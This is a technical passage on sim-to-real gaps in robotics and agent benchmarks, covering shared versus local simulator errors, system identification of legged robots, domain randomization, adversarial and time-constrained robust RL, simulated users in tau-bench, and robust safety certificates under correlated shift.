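Suppose the residual in each state is a shared part b plus a local part that is independent across states, with mean zero and variance σ². The mean squared residual is then b² + σ². An engineer who estimates b by averaging the residuals in n states, and subtracts the estimate in other states, leaves a mean squared residual there of

σ²(1 + 1/n).

This correction removes about 80 percent of the squared error when b = 2σ and n = 100, but makes the simulator slightly worse when b = 0. A correction with few parameters that reduces the error in new states is therefore evidence of a shared cause. Improvement on the data used for fitting is much weaker evidence, because a flexible enough correction can fit local errors too.

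Residuals with the same sign in many states also point to a shared cause, but a shared cause can produce residuals with opposite signs. If a simulator leaves out joint friction, the simulated joint travels too far in whichever direction it moves. The residual changes sign with the direction of motion, but a single friction coefficient predicts it in both directions.

A failed correction is harder to interpret, because the errors may be local or may share a cause that the correction has no parameter for.

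### Motors, delay and inertia

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hung four-legged robots in the air and moved all their joints at once, with commands of rising frequency. They then searched for the simulator parameters that best reproduced the recorded joint positions, and about 20 seconds of data were enough. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such parameters: an inertia, a damping coefficient, a friction torque and a position offset for each joint, plus one delay for all commands.

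The researchers then ran a harder test on the ground with ANYmal, a quadruped of about 53 kg. They trained policies in both the uncorrected and corrected simulators, with identical rewards and without randomizing the robot's dynamics. When told to walk forward at 1 metre per second, the policy from the uncorrected simulator lost control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy from the corrected simulator walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. The uncorrected policy could still turn on the spot, so the same model errors hurt performance more in some tasks than in others.

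The data came only from legs swinging freely, but the corrections still worked when the feet bore the robot's weight. They could not have transferred if the errors were specific to each state. Walking is a coarse test, though, and doesn't show how much error remained.

Although 48 of the 49 parameters each belong to a single joint, an error in any of them affects many states, so it isn't local in the sense that matters for rectangularity. If each joint could take ten positions, the robot would have a trillion postures, and the friction in its left knee would affect every posture in which that knee moves. Joints of the same type also came out with similar inertia and damping, so the number of separate causes is probably well below 49.

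The clearest shared error is the delay, which Bjelonic and colleagues found to be 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan, a robot built at ETH Zurich. At ANYmal's top joint speed of 8.5 radians per second, a joint turns about 3.7 degrees in that time, while a joint at rest doesn't move. The size and direction of the error therefore differ from state to state, but the same delay accounts for all of these errors.

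Bench tests on a single motor revealed another source of shared error. The motor's firmware makes adjustments to compensate for friction and other effects. With these switched off, the fitted inertia of the bare drive was within 2 percent of the calculated value, and that of a mass attached to a lever was within 15 percent. With them on, the motor behaved as if it had an extra 0.0081 kg m² of inertia, about half of what the drive really has. The extra amount was roughly the same under all five loads, so anyone who ignored the firmware would have made the same error in every test.

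Bjelonic and colleagues also found that an error of constant sign remained after an existing correction, a neural network from ANYmal's manufacturer that predicts the motors' response. In the air, the network left one hip joint about 5 degrees off its true position on average. A policy trained with the network still reached the same 0.85 metres per second when walking.

Training can make a shared error more harmful. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a low-cost robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that in early experiments the policy learned rapid, jerky leg movements that carried the simulated robot forward but not the real one. An optimizer tries many behaviours and keeps whichever earns the most reward, so it tends to select behaviours whose reward the simulator overestimates. An average residual on ordinary movements can therefore understate the error a trained policy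 will encounter. The robot's cheaper motor also responded one time step late, a delay that the simulator did not yet include.

### Errors built into the model's structure

Some robot legs have the knee motor near the hip and use a linkage to move the lower leg. Simulators often replace the linkage with a simple chain of hip and knee, which is easier to compute. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out what this simplification omits.

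Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the speeds of the hip and knee joints, and J the inertia of the knee motor. On the real leg, the motor turns at the combined speed ω₁ + ω₂, so its kinetic energy is

½J(ω₁ + ω₂)².

The chain model uses ½Jω₂² instead. If both joints turn the same way at equal speeds, the real motor has four times the simulated energy, so the simulated leg is too easy to accelerate. If they turn in opposite directions at equal speeds, the real motor stands still, and the simulated leg is too hard to accelerate. The same missing term causes both errors, and its size depends on a single measured inertia, 0.0162 kg m². A rectangular set would let J vary from state to state, even though each leg has only one knee motor, whose inertia is fixed.

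Hong and colleagues restored this term, the corresponding damping term, and the linkage's inertia. They also measured a command delay of 3 milliseconds, but they included it in every simulator they compared, so it does not explain any of the improvement below.

| Motion of the real robot | What they compared | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| leg moving in the air | joint position | 80.9% |
| leg moving in the air | joint torque | 82.1% |
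| body pitching over planted feet | force from the ground | 62.4% |
| walking in a circle | body motion relative to the command | 43% (from 17.3% to 9.9%) |

The first three rows give root-mean-square errors, so an 80.9 percent reduction removes more than 96 percent of the mean squared error. In free air, a few missing terms caused almost all of this simulator's error. With the feet on the ground, a larger part of the error remained after correction, and restoring the linkage's inertia no longer helped. Restoring the motor terms alone cut the error in ground force by 65.1 percent, slightly more than the full correction did.

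The same kind of linkage shows how a shared error can look like a persistent local one. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) fitted inertia and friction for the legs of the Unitree B1, a commercial quadruped. With a simplified leg model that left out the four-bar linkage, the fit improved the predicted torque at both hip joints but not at the knee. The linkage affects the knee in every state, but no choice of friction or inertia could make up for its absence from the model.

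### Corrections from walking to running

A correction can also be a neural network. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded 6.5 minutes of walking on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They replayed the recorded commands in simulation and trained networks to adjust each command so that the simulated joints moved like the real ones. Joints with the same type of motor share a network, so there are five networks in total.

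These networks have roughly 17,500 weights each, so they aren't small corrections, but their inputs restrict what they can learn. For each joint, a network receives only the last three values of the joint's speed and of its distance from the target position, covering 60 milliseconds. It has no information about the robot's posture, its location or what the other joints are doing, so it can only learn how a type of motor responds and can't memorize an error specific to one place or stance.

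Fey and colleagues then tested the networks on running, which was not in the training data, and the simulator's error in total torque use fell by 69.2 percent. That is strong evidence of a shared cause, but the error at individual joints may have fallen by less. The measure adds up the absolute torques of all joints over time, so an overestimate at the hip can cancel an underestimate at the ankle.

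Policies trained in the corrected simulator also worked better on the robot. They used 20 percent less torque when running. When the robot had to pull down on an elastic band with a set force, the error in that force was 43 percent smaller. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the policy from the uncorrected simulator overheated the motors within a few seconds, while the policy from the corrected simulator kept running. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction, because only the policies from the uncorrected simulator trained with randomized robot parameters.

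An older example, from outside walking research, is a robot arm that plays air hockey. In *What Went Wrong?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with 64 adjustable simulator parameters and used an algorithm to learn which ones affected the pucks' paths. In a test between two simulators, only eight did. One was the damping of the right-hand wall. The damping of the other three walls dropped out because the pucks rarely hit them hard. The number of causes that matter therefore depends on which states the system reaches during the task.

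With the real table's fan at low speed, retuning the simulator cut the average difference between simulated and real paths from 7.60 to 4.02 and raised the share of successful shots from zero to 80 percent. At high speed, the difference fell from 6.07 to 3.97, and success rose from 20 to 75 percent. More than half of the path error remained in both cases. Huang and colleagues point out that the fan sits under the centre of the table, so the air lifts the pucks unevenly and somewhat at random, which no single friction value can reproduce. Removing the shared part of the error was still enough to make the policy fairly reliable.

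### Contact and other local errors

Simulator error is most likely to be local when it comes from contact. Simulators commonly let a foot sink slightly into the floor and compute the force from the depth. In the model that Fey and colleagues used, raising the robot's body by 2 millimetres roughly halves the force on the foot, and tilting it by 2 degrees changes the supporting moment by about 45 percent. These figures describe the simulator's sensitivity, not a measured error on the robot. But floors and soles are rarely even to within 2 millimetres, so the force at one step may be of little use in predicting the force at the next.

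Local errors can also distort the estimate of a shared error. Fey and colleagues trained some corrections on replays that began with the feet at poorly estimated heights. This made the contact forces wrong from the start, and the networks learned to compensate as if the motors were at fault. In a test between two simulators, policies based on these corrections stayed upright for 20 seconds in only 49.8 percent of runs, compared with 96.7 percent when the training replays began with realistic contact forces.

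### A fit that removed little error

The strongest contrary result comes from the Booster K1, another humanoid. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) fitted 60 parameters: 22 joint frictions, 22 motor inertias, and a response lag and a speed-dependent strength for each of eight motor groups. These are much the same causes of error as on ANYmal. On movements not used for fitting, the weighted sum of squared prediction errors fell by only 14.4 percent, and the average error in joint position fell from 1.146 to 1.074 degrees.

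Better data would probably not have changed this result much. Shin and colleagues designed the robot's movements to make the parameters as easy to tell apart as possible, yet ordinary movements gave an 11.9 percent reduction. They also report limited gains in controlling the real robot.

One explanation is that the original simulator was already accurate, with joint errors of about 1 degree. Another is that the main errors lay outside the 60 parameters. These leave out contact, as well as the mass and balance of the body, which Shin and colleagues could not identify with onboard sensors alone. In a simulated test with a Unitree Go2 quadruped, where every error lay in the 50 parameters being fitted, identification cut the fall rate from 22.4 percent to 0.7 percent. The contrast suggests that most of the K1's remaining error comes from outside the fitted parameters, but it doesn't show whether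 the source is shared or local.

Shin and colleagues also explain how a simulator can match its data perfectly and still be wrong. In their example, the next position of an object is

current position + θ × force − φ × velocity,

apart from noise, where θ is how readily the object responds to the force and φ is its damping. Suppose the velocity stays at 0.8 times the force throughout the recording. Each step then changes the position by (θ − 0.8φ) times the force, so the data determine only that combination. The pairs θ = 1, φ = 0.5 and θ = 1.4, φ = 1 both give 0.6, and no amount of such data can separate them. When the object is braking, and the velocity is −0.8 times the force, the two pairs predict 1.4 and 2.2.

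The errors in θ and φ cancel in every state like those in the recording but add up in every braking state. An engineer who checked only the fit would conclude that the simulator had no systematic error. For the same reason, Bjelonic and colleagues took the gains of ANYmal's joint controllers as known instead of fitting them. Multiplying the inertia, damping and gains by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged.

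### Which errors are shared, local or changing

Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of causes of simulator error, from flexible limbs to lost data packets. The table combines their list with the measurements above and sorts the main physical causes by how far their effects reach and how long they last.

| Cause | Where it changes the transitions | How it varies over time |
|---|---|---|
| command delay, motor firmware | wherever joints move or accelerate | fixed until someone changes the settings |
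| inertia of motors and limbs, missing linkages | wherever joints accelerate | fixed |
| payload | every state while the robot carries it | changes at pick-up and drop-off |
| joint friction | every state in which that joint moves | drifts with temperature and wear |
| battery | all motors at once, mainly under heavy load | varies with charge, age and recent load |
| friction of the floor | a whole floor or a single patch | differs by place and can change during a run |
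| foot contact | one foot at one step | irregular |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, where researchers fitted a few quantities and the error then fell on movements they had not used for fitting. For these causes, an uncertainty set with one shared, fixed value is the natural choice.

Drift is harder to capture in short experiments. Fey and colleagues say that their networks miss the effects of motor temperature, which changes too slowly to show up in a few minutes of data. Bjelonic and colleagues likewise warn that heat and ageing shift the values they fitted. An uncertainty set built around a cool, new robot may therefore exclude the same robot an hour or a year later. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also lists motor heating, along with contact and nonlinear friction, among the errors that remain after engineers fit a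 simulator's parameters.

The battery is a shared cause of error that also depends on what the policy does. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that heavy loads lower the battery's voltage, which immediately reduces the torque available to the motors. A policy that ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation peaked near 3 on the real ANYmal robot because the battery reached its 32-ampere current limit. This error appears when the policy demands the most from the battery. Neither one fixed value nor independent values for each state describe it well, but a simulator that tracked the battery's charge and load as part of the state could predict much of it.

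Local errors remain after the known shared causes are accounted for, but their size is hard to measure. On Hong and colleagues' robot, for instance, the known shared terms accounted for nearly all the squared error in joint position in the air but less than half of the gap in walking. The remainder is only an upper limit on local error, since it may include error from shared causes that nobody has modelled yet.

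### Simulated users and tools

Developers of language-model agents also rely on simulators. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a user and calling software tools, and another language model plays the user. The simulated user's replies are part of the transition kernel because they determine what the agent faces next.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users varied less and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent higher than people did. These differences run in a consistent direction over many tasks, as would be expected if they had a shared cause.

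Simulator errors don't always shift measured success in the same direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from τ-bench with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Adding a constant to every score would therefore make the scores more accurate for one group of tasks and less accurate for the other, though a correction that depended on difficulty might work. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and an average over all users can hide an error that affects everyone in one group.

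Test environments can also leave out conditions that agents will meet in use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of tool calls, which benchmarks usually test in English. Across five models, the error rate was between 4 and 14 percent for requests in English and between 28.5 and 49.5 percent for requests in Chinese. Every model also had a higher error rate in Hindi and Igbo than in English. According to the study, many of these failures occur when the model interprets the request correctly and picks the right tool, but fills in a value in the user's language where the software expects English. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but an English-only test can't measure that.

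Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Testing against several simulators would average out these differences, but it would not remove a tendency to cooperate that all the simulators share.

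## Which training methods hold up when shared parameters shift?

Engineers rarely compute a robust policy exactly for a real robot, because its states are continuous and its model is a simulator, not a table. They usually train a neural network in the simulator while varying its physical parameters, so the policy learns to tolerate errors in them. The main training methods differ in how often the parameters change and whether they are set randomly or by an adversary.

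### Average, worst case and memory

Domain randomization draws one set of physical parameters, such as friction, payload and motor delay, at random for each episode and maximizes the average return over the draws. All the states in an episode share the same draw, so the method preserves the correlation between model errors in different states. It gives no worst-case bound, because a policy can have a high average return and still fail at a few parameter values.

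Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a second neural network that learns to lower the policy's return. The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced by Lerrel Pinto and coauthors in 2017. If the adversary controls the physical parameters, sees the state and the action, and can choose new parameters at every step, it is as powerful as one choosing from the sa-rectangular extension, so the links between states are lost. Like the searches described earlier, a trained adversary may miss the worst case, so the return it finds is not a guarantee.

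These objectives lead to different decisions on the two-bridge route. The chances of crossing are again t and 1 − t, with t between 0.2 and 0.8, and a detour has a known chance of success.

| What the policy trains against | Value of the bridges | Choice if the detour succeeds with 0.10 | Choice if it succeeds with 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a random t for each trip, averaged | 0.22 | bridges | bridges |
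| the worst t for each trip | 0.16 | bridges | detour |
| the worst t at each bridge | 0.04 | detour | detour |

If the detour succeeds with 0.18, domain randomization still sends the traveller over the bridges, where the worst case is only 0.16.

Adaptive policies also usually train on randomized parameters, but they have a memory of recent sensor readings, from which they can infer how slippery the floor is now. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a widely used version, uses a network to compress these readings into a short vector that stands in for the hidden parameters. This works only if the states share a parameter, as the courier's parcels do. A network that maximizes average return also has no worst-case guarantee, unlike the courier's best policy.

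### Letting the parameters drift

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether rectangularity makes these methods too cautious. Its adversary can change a vector ψ of physical parameters by at most L per step. The same vector applies to every state, so at any moment the whole model has one friction value.

This limit makes the adversary's current options depend on its past choices, which the usual robust Bellman equation can't represent. Zouitine and colleagues therefore add ψ to the state, much as the deviation-budget model adds the number of deviations used so far. The adversary's move becomes a change b in the parameters, and the update is

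new v(s, ψ) = max over π(s, ψ) of min over b, with ‖b‖ ≤ L, of the expected value of [ r(s, a) + γv(s′, ψ + b) ],

where s′ follows the transition probabilities for ψ + b. Repeated updates converge by the same contraction argument as before, without any rectangularity assumption. If L is large enough to cross the whole parameter range in one step, the adversary can choose freely again. If L is zero, the parameters never change.

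The convergence result requires a policy that observes ψ. Three versions of the algorithm differ in what the policy observes:

- Oracle-TC observes the state and the true parameters.
- Stacked-TC observes the state, the previous state and the previous action, which together give some evidence about the parameters.
- Vanilla TC observes only the state.

For the last two, there is only a bound on how quickly the robust return can change as the model drifts. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities that move by a total of 0.001 per step, the bound allows a change of 9.9 per step. The return can't exceed 100, so after eleven steps the bound no longer rules out any change.

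The experiments used five walking, running and standing tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with three uncertain parameters, such as ground friction and the masses of the torso and a thigh. Zouitine and colleagues scaled each parameter to range from 0 to 1 and set L to 0.001. They added the drift limit to RARL and to M2TD3, a 2022 method that also trains against worst-case parameters, and compared the results with the unmodified versions of both, domain randomization, and TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection against model error. They trained every method for five million steps with each of ten random seeds.

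Scores in the table are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each task, then averaged over the five tasks. The drift test trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The other two tests ran five episodes on each of 1,000 fixed parameter combinations. All three tests varied the shared parameters within the range used in training.

| Method | The policy observes | Worst drift found | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
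|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanilla TC with M2TD3 | state | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked-TC with M2TD3 | state and last transition | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle-TC with M2TD3 | state and parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| vanilla TC with RARL | state | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| domain randomization | state | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | state | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
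| Oracle RARL | state and parameters | −0.86 | −0.25 | −1.04 |

Limiting the drift greatly improved average performance but hardly changed the worst case over fixed parameters. The scores of 1.02 and 1.00 have standard deviations of 0.68 and 1.01 across seeds. The comparison also varied widely by task. Vanilla TC with M2TD3 had a higher worst score than M2TD3 alone on four tasks, but on Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored −271 against M2TD3's 2,323.

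The drift test is much milder than its name suggests. On Ant, the same vanilla TC policy scored 7,181 against the drifting adversary, close to its average of 7,367 over fixed parameters. The adversary is allowed to keep the parameters constant, so if it could also choose their starting values, it could hold the score to about −271. Presumably the parameters started at ordinary values and moved too slowly to do much damage. At 0.001 per step, a single parameter takes a whole 1,000-step episode to cross its full range.

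The size of the gain is uncertain for two more reasons. The time-constrained version of M2TD3 also replaced the original's set of candidate worst-case parameters with a single adversary network, so the drift limit wasn't the only change. RARL kept its own kind of adversary, and adding the limit raised its drift score from −0.08 to 1.46, but domain randomization did as well without any adversary. The scaling also inflates small differences. On the standing-up task, M2TD3's raw drift score was less than 2 percent below TD3's.

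In further tests, the parameters followed a preset path or moved at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit. The time-constrained policies usually did best again, though sometimes by very little. On Ant with logarithmic drift, the best time-constrained policy that did not observe the parameters scored 7,910, and domain randomization scored 7,883.

These results favour training against slowly changing parameters over training against parameters that can jump. They don't guarantee robustness, because the grid leaves gaps between its 1,000 points and training an adversary can produce a weak attack. Zouitine and colleagues checked that their adversaries' results levelled off during training, but results also level off when a search is stuck at a local minimum. Comparing policies under the same search is still informative, although the search may work better against some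 policies than others.

### Rectangularity or failed optimization?

RARL scored below the unprotected TD3 on two of the three tests. It may have been too cautious because its adversary could change the parameters freely, but the results with Oracle RARL suggest another explanation, that training failed to find good policies. Oracle RARL's policy observes the parameters but can ignore them, so with perfect training it would do at least as well as RARL on the training objective. It scored lower than RARL on all three tests, though this isn't proof because none of them measures that exact objective.

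Adversarial training can fail even when there are no states to link. Suppose the policy picks a number x, the adversary picks a number y, both lie between −1 and 1, and the payoff is xy. The best the policy can guarantee is 0, by choosing x = 0. If each player takes a gradient step of size η, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx, so

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The pair moves away from the solution at every step until it reaches the limits. Yu and colleagues (2026) use this game in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* to explain why adversarial training oscillates. To fix this, they train the policy against a growing collection of past worst cases, not just the latest one. In the game, this converges to x = 0.

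The difficulty also appears in simple control problems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work that found RARL unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a case control theory can solve exactly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) reports that noisy sampling succeeded on tasks where ordinary optimization had failed, such as balancing an inverted pendulum. If changing the optimizer fixes the failure, the uncertainty set can't fully explain it.

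Other failures come from the adversary's limited range of attacks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) objects to training against a single adversary because a deterministic adversary always pushes the same way in a given state, so the policy never has to prepare for a push in the opposite direction. It also notes that an adversary that can only alter the robot's actions may be unable to imitate the changes in dynamics that matter in deployment.

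If some parameters make the task impossible, every policy has the same worst case, and the worst-case objective is no help in choosing between them. To avoid this, So and colleagues look for the largest set of parameters under which a policy can stay safe, and train for the worst case within it. The policy observes the parameter vector, and the links between states remain because the vector is fixed within each episode. In simulation, their policies covered over 50 percent more of the difficult cases than the best existing method in a comparison that included domain randomization and RARL. The test parameters came from the same ranges as the training ones. The paper proves convergence only for an idealized version of the method, so the experiments don't guarantee that the policies are safe for every parameter in the set.

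### Wider ranges and harder draws

A natural way to protect a policy is to widen the range of training parameters until it includes the expected shift. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of range widths in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three common algorithms on 18 simulated tasks at five levels of randomization, from none to very wide, and tested the policies near the nominal parameters and after a shift. The shift changed shared quantities such as mass, friction, damping and delay. The shifted values lay outside the two narrowest training ranges, partly inside the middle one, and inside the two widest.

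All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none benefited consistently more than the others. Whether a wider training range helped depended on the task, the algorithm and the test, even though the two widest ranges contained every test value. A single policy has to work for all the parameters it trains on, and the best behaviour on a dry floor may work poorly on ice.

Training can also keep the same parameter range but sample its difficult parts more often. *Fast and Robust* (2025) tested such a method on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robot arms, with physical parameters that varied between episodes. It judged policies by their average return in the worst tenth of cases, a stricter measure than the overall average but not a true worst case. On that measure, choosing harder and more varied parameters beat uniform sampling by more than 8 percent on every task, and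 by 73 percent on the lander. The method still draws parameters once per episode, so training becomes more cautious while model errors within an episode stay correlated.

The broadest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), only partly shows which methods hold up when shared parameters shift. It tested 17 algorithms under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do best on the type of shift they were said to handle. The disturbances included altered dynamics, noisy observations, delays and changed tasks, so the overall average mixes shared errors with independent noise. The robust methods included RARL and domain randomization but not M2TD3 or the time-constrained algorithms, so the benchmark neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024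 results.

### Tests on physical robots

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg under two large changes in shared parameters. The robot carried an extra 15 kg in one test and walked on an oiled surface in the other. Both conditions lay outside the range used to train its original policy, which covered loads from 1 kg below normal to 3 kg above and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2.

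The researchers collected about 30 minutes of data in each condition, used them to adjust a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrained the policy inside that model. On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. That is a clear improvement, but at 95 percent confidence, five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent.

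Dai and colleagues compared more methods in simulation, where a friction coefficient of 0.25 replaced the oil. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three training seeds.

| Method | Extra 15 kg | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| narrow randomization | 3.3 | 53.7 |
| wide randomization | 0 | 0 |
| RMA, trained on the wide range | 70.0 | 94.7 |
| parameters fitted to the data, then retraining | 96.0 | 0 |
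| retraining in the learned model | 97.3 | 98.7 |

The policy trained on the wide range, which included both conditions, learned to walk on its knees. This kept it stable over the whole range, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because the task was to walk upright. RMA was trained on the same range and did far better, which suggests that inferring the current parameters let it avoid this compromise. It still walked less accurately and used more power than the policy retrained in the learned model.

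Fitted parameters scored zero because the friction estimate was 0.89, more than three times the true value. Training on one wrong value was worse than training on a narrow range that also missed the true one. The learned model did not rely on a few physical parameters, but it could be wrong in other ways. When its data came from a single policy, it predicted that a candidate policy would walk steadily, but the policy collapsed immediately in the full simulator. Collecting the same amount of data with 320 different policies raised the normalized return after retraining from 0.15 to 0.90.

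The hardware results don't show which method is best, because only narrow randomization and retraining were tested on the real robot. The methods also had different information, since the retrained policy had half an hour of data from the exact condition it would face, while RMA had only its recent sensor readings.

RMA did less well in an earlier hardware test. *ZSL-RPPO* (2024) compared policies for a four-legged robot over several kinds of terrain, with five runs for each. Adding randomized errors in the motors and in the robot's estimate of its position improved success on the real robot, but RMA and a related method did worse under this stronger randomization. Both train a teacher that sees the simulator's hidden parameters, then train a student to imitate it from sensor readings alone, and the student imitated the teacher imperfectly. A policy with memory that learned directly from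 rewards avoided this problem. Contact and friction vary across real terrain, so these runs did not isolate a shared parameter.

The best hardware evidence for adversarial training comes from disturbances that vary over time. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a four-legged robot's policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons still failed when a trained adversary timed pushes within the same limit. Random pushes had rarely combined into a harmful sequence during the original training. Further training against the adversary's attacks produced a policy that withstood them on the real robot. A wrong payload doesn't respond to the robot's movements as the adversary does, so the result can't be carried over to shared parameters.

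A policy that succeeds in simulation can also fail completely on the real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one policy without randomization or noise. It survived 95 percent of simulated runs, compared with 91 and 94 percent for two policies trained with randomization. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization shook violently and fell at once. The simulated test of the unrandomized policy also had no noise or randomization, so it could not reveal this weakness. Because both were removed together, the experiment doesn't show whether the policies failed because the shared parameters weren't varied or because there was no noise in training.

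### Changes absent from training

Training on some disturbances occasionally helps with others. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied domain randomization to a small language model that calls software tools. The training disturbances did not include runtime errors, yet training reduced the score lost to such errors by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27 percent. The model had become more persistent. On tests with temporary errors, failures from omitting a necessary call fell from about 380 to 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from about 430 to 460. Retrying works because temporary errors go away, so it would not help with a tool whose behaviour had changed permanently.

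Another response to an unfamiliar environment is to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that imitate an expert and may halt when their training no longer determines what to do. The learner has the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the states the expert visited in the new one. It selects a small set of policies that all fit the training data and follows one of them as long as the others agree with it.

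With enough data, the policy's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's by at most a chosen ε, no matter how the dynamics have changed. For deterministic policies, the number of recorded runs needed grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend directly on the length of the task. The bound is proved and requires neither an uncertainty set nor rectangularity. It limits how often the policy stops in the training environment but not in the new one, so a robot that always stopped at the first corner on greasy floors would still satisfy it.

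## What does a robust safety guarantee certify under correlated shift?

Tests show how a policy performs under the shifts that someone thought to try. A robust certificate also covers untested shifts, provided the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set, but a common cause of error can push the kernel outside that set.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose a planner builds an uncertainty set U from data. Let P* be the true kernel and L(π) be the worst-case return of policy π over U.

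If U contains P*, then R(π, P*) ≥ L(π) for every policy π. So if U contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds with at least that probability.

The proof has two steps:

1. L(π) is the minimum of R(π, P) over the kernels in U, so it can't exceed R(π, P) for any of them. If P* is one of them, then L(π) ≤ R(π, P*).
2. The bound therefore holds whenever U contains P*, so it is at least as likely to hold as U is to contain P*.

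Schnitzer and colleagues prove the theorem this way for kernels that share parameters, but the argument works for a set of any shape. It also covers all policies at once, so the planner can use the same data to build the set and choose the policy.

The probability 1 − δ is taken over the data collection, not the runs that follow. If many teams each gathered their own data and built a 95 percent set, at least 95 percent of those sets would contain P* in the long run. Any one set either contains P* or doesn't. If it doesn't, the policy may still do better than L(π), because it can perform better under a kernel outside the set than under the worst one inside, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

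### When correlation can't break the bound

A rectangular set contains every combination of the errors the planner allows in each state. If the true error in every state is within its allowance, the set contains the true kernel, however strongly the errors are correlated. For example, if the planner allows the warehouse robot a skid rate of 2 to 20 percent at each corner, the bound holds on a floor where the tyres skid on 15 percent of turns at all forty corners.

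The bound may still be too low to be useful. For the Mars rover, the original intervals guaranteed only a success probability of at least 0, which is true of every policy and so can't help anyone choose between them.

A rectangular set gives no protection if the allowances are too narrow. If a planner gave each of the forty corners the interval from 10,000 simulated turns, 3.6 to 6.4 percent, the resulting set would exclude the real floor at every corner.

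### Twenty stages and one common cause

Shrinking the uncertainty set can raise a bound that is too low to be useful. Suppose a job has 20 stages and fails if any of them fails. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.99 on the nominal model, or 0.95 if its conditions have shifted. The full rectangular set allows every stage to shift, so the certified success probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If a planner considers so many shifts implausible and allows at most two, the certified probability rises to 0.99¹⁸ × 0.95², or about 0.75, but this bound is guaranteed only when no more than two stages shift.

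Now suppose all 20 stages use the same gripper, and it wears out. Every stage shifts, and the true probability of success is 0.36, less than half the certified figure. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply because the true kernel lies outside the planner's set.

| Uncertainty set | Certified probability of success | Contains a shift in all 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| nominal model only | 0.82 | no |
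| at most two shifted stages | 0.75 | no |
| L2 ball just large enough for two full shifts | 0.63 | no |
| each stage separately between 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.54 | no |
| one shared success rate between 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.36 | yes |
| each stage separately between 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.36 | yes |

The fourth set fails even though it is rectangular. The fifth set links all the stages but certifies no more than the full rectangular set, because the lowest rate is worst for every stage, so 0.36 is not overcautious in this example.

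The shift lies far outside the L2 ball. Each shifted stage moves 0.04 of probability from success to failure, so the ball must have a radius of 0.08 to include a shift in two stages and 0.25 to include a shift in all 20.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed these deviation budgets and justified their size with a theorem. If stages deviate independently, and A is the sum of their probabilities of deviating, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is at most

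A + ⅓ ln(1/δ) × (1 + √(1 + 18A / ln(1/δ))).

If each of the 20 stages has a 1 percent chance of shifting, then A = 0.2 and the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 2.7, so a budget of two shifts is enough. The probability of staying within that budget, calculated directly, is 99.9 percent.

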